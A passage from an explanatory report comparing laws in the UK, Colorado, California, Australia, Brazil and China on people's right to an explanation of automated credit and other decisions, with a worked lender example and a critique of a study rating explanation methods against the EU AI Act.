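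The British government accepted that the reform "could potentially lead to discrimination" but considered the risk proportionate to the economic benefit. The UK's data access rules still allow people to ask for information about the logic of an automated decision, but British courts do not have to follow the EU court's 2025 ruling on what that information must contain.

Sargeant would move the duty out of data protection law and give everyone refused credit a right to know why, whether a person or a program made the decision. This is the American approach, and it removes lenders' incentive to add a token human reviewer. It would help only credit applicants, though, unless Parliament passed similar laws for hiring, housing and other fields.

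### Colorado and California

Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The original law required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by high-risk systems. According to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, the new law, signed on 14 May 2026, drops that duty, along with compulsory impact assessments and risk-management programmes. It focuses on what people are told after a decision goes against them.

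Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. It covers a decision only if the software's output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor. A deployer must disclose that it uses such software, and can do so with a prominent public notice. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, it must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language and explain how to request more information.

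On request, the person can learn the software's name, version and developer, and the kinds and sources of personal data it used. The person can also correct false data and have someone reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must meet the usual standard for meaningful human review and not simply default to the software's output.

The statute entitles the affected person only to an account of the software's role, and does not expressly require the deployer to explain why the software produced its output. The reviewer, however, must be able to find out the principal factors. A deployer can withhold trade secrets if it tells the person it is doing so. Borrowers are entitled to more, because federal law already requires lenders to give them the principal reasons for a refusal. Colorado accepts the federal letter in place of its own only if the letter also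 meets the state's requirements, so a lender may have to add a few lines about its software.

The attorney general must adopt rules on the details by 1 January 2027. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, reported that the first draft, published on 11 August, set out what the notices must contain and when software "materially influences" a decision. A revised draft followed on 6 October, and a public hearing took place on 26 October.

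Elon Musk's company xAI added to the uncertainty in April 2026 by challenging the 2024 law in court. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that the case was continuing and that enforcement was suspended. The new law drops much of what the 2024 law required, so xAI may have to rewrite its case to stop the new one.

California's rules start on the same day but cover fewer systems. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, they cover software only if it "substantially replaces" human decision-making. A company falls outside the rules if its reviewers know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. The rules also exclude companies that have less than about $28 million in annual revenue, handle data on fewer than 100,000 people or households and don't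 make most of their money from selling or sharing data.

Where the rules apply, people get more than they do in Colorado. The business must tell them beforehand which categories of data affect the output and how it will use that output. Afterwards, they can ask for the output about them and the parameters that produced it. The business must also offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision, with exceptions such as some hiring tools.

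California and Britain therefore both release a deployer from these duties once a qualified person takes part in the decision. This may encourage better reviews. But in the experiments described earlier, radiologists and other professionals often accepted wrong advice, and under these laws the people affected would have no right to know what that advice was based on. Colorado's law avoids this problem by making its duties depend on whether the software affected the result.

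### Australia, Brazil and China

From 10 December 2026, Australian organisations must state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their software makes and what kinds of personal information it uses to make them. The rule also covers software that does something "substantially and directly related" to a decision a person makes. These disclosures can alert the public to a system that nobody knew about, but they do not explain individual decisions. Under this rule, the agency behind Robodebt could have disclosed that it used tax data to identify debts without mentioning that it divided annual income by 26.

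Brazil's data protection law allows people to request a review of a fully automated decision and clear information about its criteria, except for trade secrets. The reviewer does not have to be human. In December 2024 the Brazilian Senate passed an AI bill that would add a right to an explanation, and sent it to the lower house. China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, gives people the right to an explanation of automated decisions that have a major effect on their interests. They can also refuse a decision that software makes alone.

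### The same refusal under three laws

The invented lender refuses its applicant, whose file still contains the stranger's missed payment. An employee glanced at the score and confirmed the refusal.

Under the Consumer Credit Directive, a credit applicant who learns that the lender used automated processing can ask for an explanation, even if an employee glanced at the result. A good reply would give the score, the threshold and the points deducted, for example 60 for each of two missed payments. An applicant who recognises only one of those missed payments could then ask for a review. A less helpful lender might describe its scoring only in general terms, and the applicant would then have to argue that this does not explain how the scoring affected the decision.

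Under the UK's Articles 22A to 22D, the applicant gets none of the new safeguards if the lender persuades the regulator that the employee's glance was meaningful. Otherwise, the letter might read: "We made this decision automatically, using your application and your credit file. You can ask for a person to review it." The applicant can object, but to know what to object to, they would need to get a copy of the credit file and find the stranger's payment there.

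Under Colorado's law, the score clearly influenced the decision, whatever the employee did. The federal part of the letter gives "missed payments" as a reason, and the state part describes the role of the score. The applicant can ask where the record came from, correct it and request a review by someone who looks at the evidence. The law doesn't let people correct the score itself, but once the false missed payment is removed, the applicant scores 460 points and the reviewer has strong grounds to approve the loan.

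Of the three explanations, only the European one is likely to show the applicant that a single correction would be enough. The Colorado applicant has a clearer route to the faulty record and receives the first letter without asking. An ideal law would combine the two approaches, which would cost this lender little because it already has all the figures.

### Matching methods to the AI Act

None of these laws specifies a method for producing explanations. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to find which existing methods best fit the AI Act. They picked ten that appear often in surveys of the field and rated each from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as stability and brevity. A legal expert on the team then decided which properties each article requires.

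One analysis of Article 86 of the EU AI Act concluded that an explanation must be faithful, stable and short, but need not be complete. This fits the article's wording, which requires only the "main elements" of a decision. Article 11's technical documentation must cover the whole model in detail before anyone uses it, so LIME and counterfactuals, which explain one case at a time, are unsuitable for it.

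The overall score is the average of three marks between 0 and 1, for faithfulness, robustness and brevity. Under Article 86, SHAP and DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals, compare as follows:

SHAP = (1.00 + 0.80 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.80

DiCE = (0.80 + 0.40 + 0.80) / 3 = 0.67

SHAP ranked first. Anchors, which produces if-then rules, followed with 0.68, and LIME's ratings come to only 0.40. DiCE loses most of its points for stability because repeated runs can produce different counterfactuals for the same person.

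This is a useful checklist, but its ranking is doubtful. SHAP got full marks for faithfulness, although in experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues it did about as well as random guessing at showing whether raising an input would raise the output. If its two faithfulness ratings fell from 5 to 3, its overall score would drop to 0.67, level with DiCE. Sovrano and colleagues found that the ranking held when they changed the legal weights, but they did not report a similar test for the ratings. ChatGPT produced the first set of ratings, and the researchers changed every one after checking the literature.

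The comparison also leaves out models that people can read directly, such as the invented lender's formula. Sovrano and colleagues warn that a high score does not prove compliance.

### Objections from consumers and business

BEUC wants official guidelines on Article 86 because it fears that the right to an explanation will otherwise become a formality. It wants companies to explain decisions without waiting for a request, and any company that thinks it owes no explanation to say why within a short, fixed time. It also wants explanations detailed enough to reveal a breach of the Act, such as a failure to supervise the system effectively, so that people can complain to the authorities.

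Automatic explanations are the most important of these demands. Many people don't know that software scored them, and American lenders have long managed to send reasons, or an offer of reasons, with every refusal. Requiring explanations to reveal breaches is more ambitious. A refused borrower can recognise a false payment record but can hardly tell from a letter whether the developer tested the model properly, which an authority with access to the documentation can judge better.

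Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups complained about possible conflicts between Colorado's rules and existing laws, and about the short time to prepare. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear. The complaint about time is reasonable, because the rules may be only weeks old when they take effect.

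Crenshaw also criticizes the draft's test for influence, which presumes that software influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw an output about the person and the decision matched it. This presumption would also apply to a careful reviewer who reached the same conclusion independently. But the deployer can rebut it with evidence of an independent review, which only the deployer has. Without the presumption, an applicant would have to prove what an employee was thinking.

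Another of Crenshaw's proposals would exclude tools that apply fixed thresholds set by people. Depending on the wording, this could exempt the simplest scoring systems, such as the invented lender's software, which refuses everyone who scores below 450. Yet simple arithmetic did serious harm in the Idaho and Robodebt cases.

The two sides also disagree about how much to disclose. The October draft would make deployers name the sources of their data and give people their final scores on request. Crenshaw would prefer to name only categories of sources, such as "consumer reporting agencies", and to keep scores private so that nobody can reconstruct the model. A category is little help to someone who needs to know which company holds the false record. People could more plausibly use scores to reconstruct a formula as short as the lender's than a model with thousands of parts.

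The EPIC privacy group and two other consumer organisations welcomed the rules as a step forward but told the attorney general that many of the rules would still let deployers "avoid responsibility". The same concern applies to enforcement, because only the attorney general can sue under the Colorado law and must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation first. The attorney general's office has told businesses that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adapt. The legislature gave the office $46,190 for this work in the first budget year, assuming it would need two-fifths of one extra employee's time.
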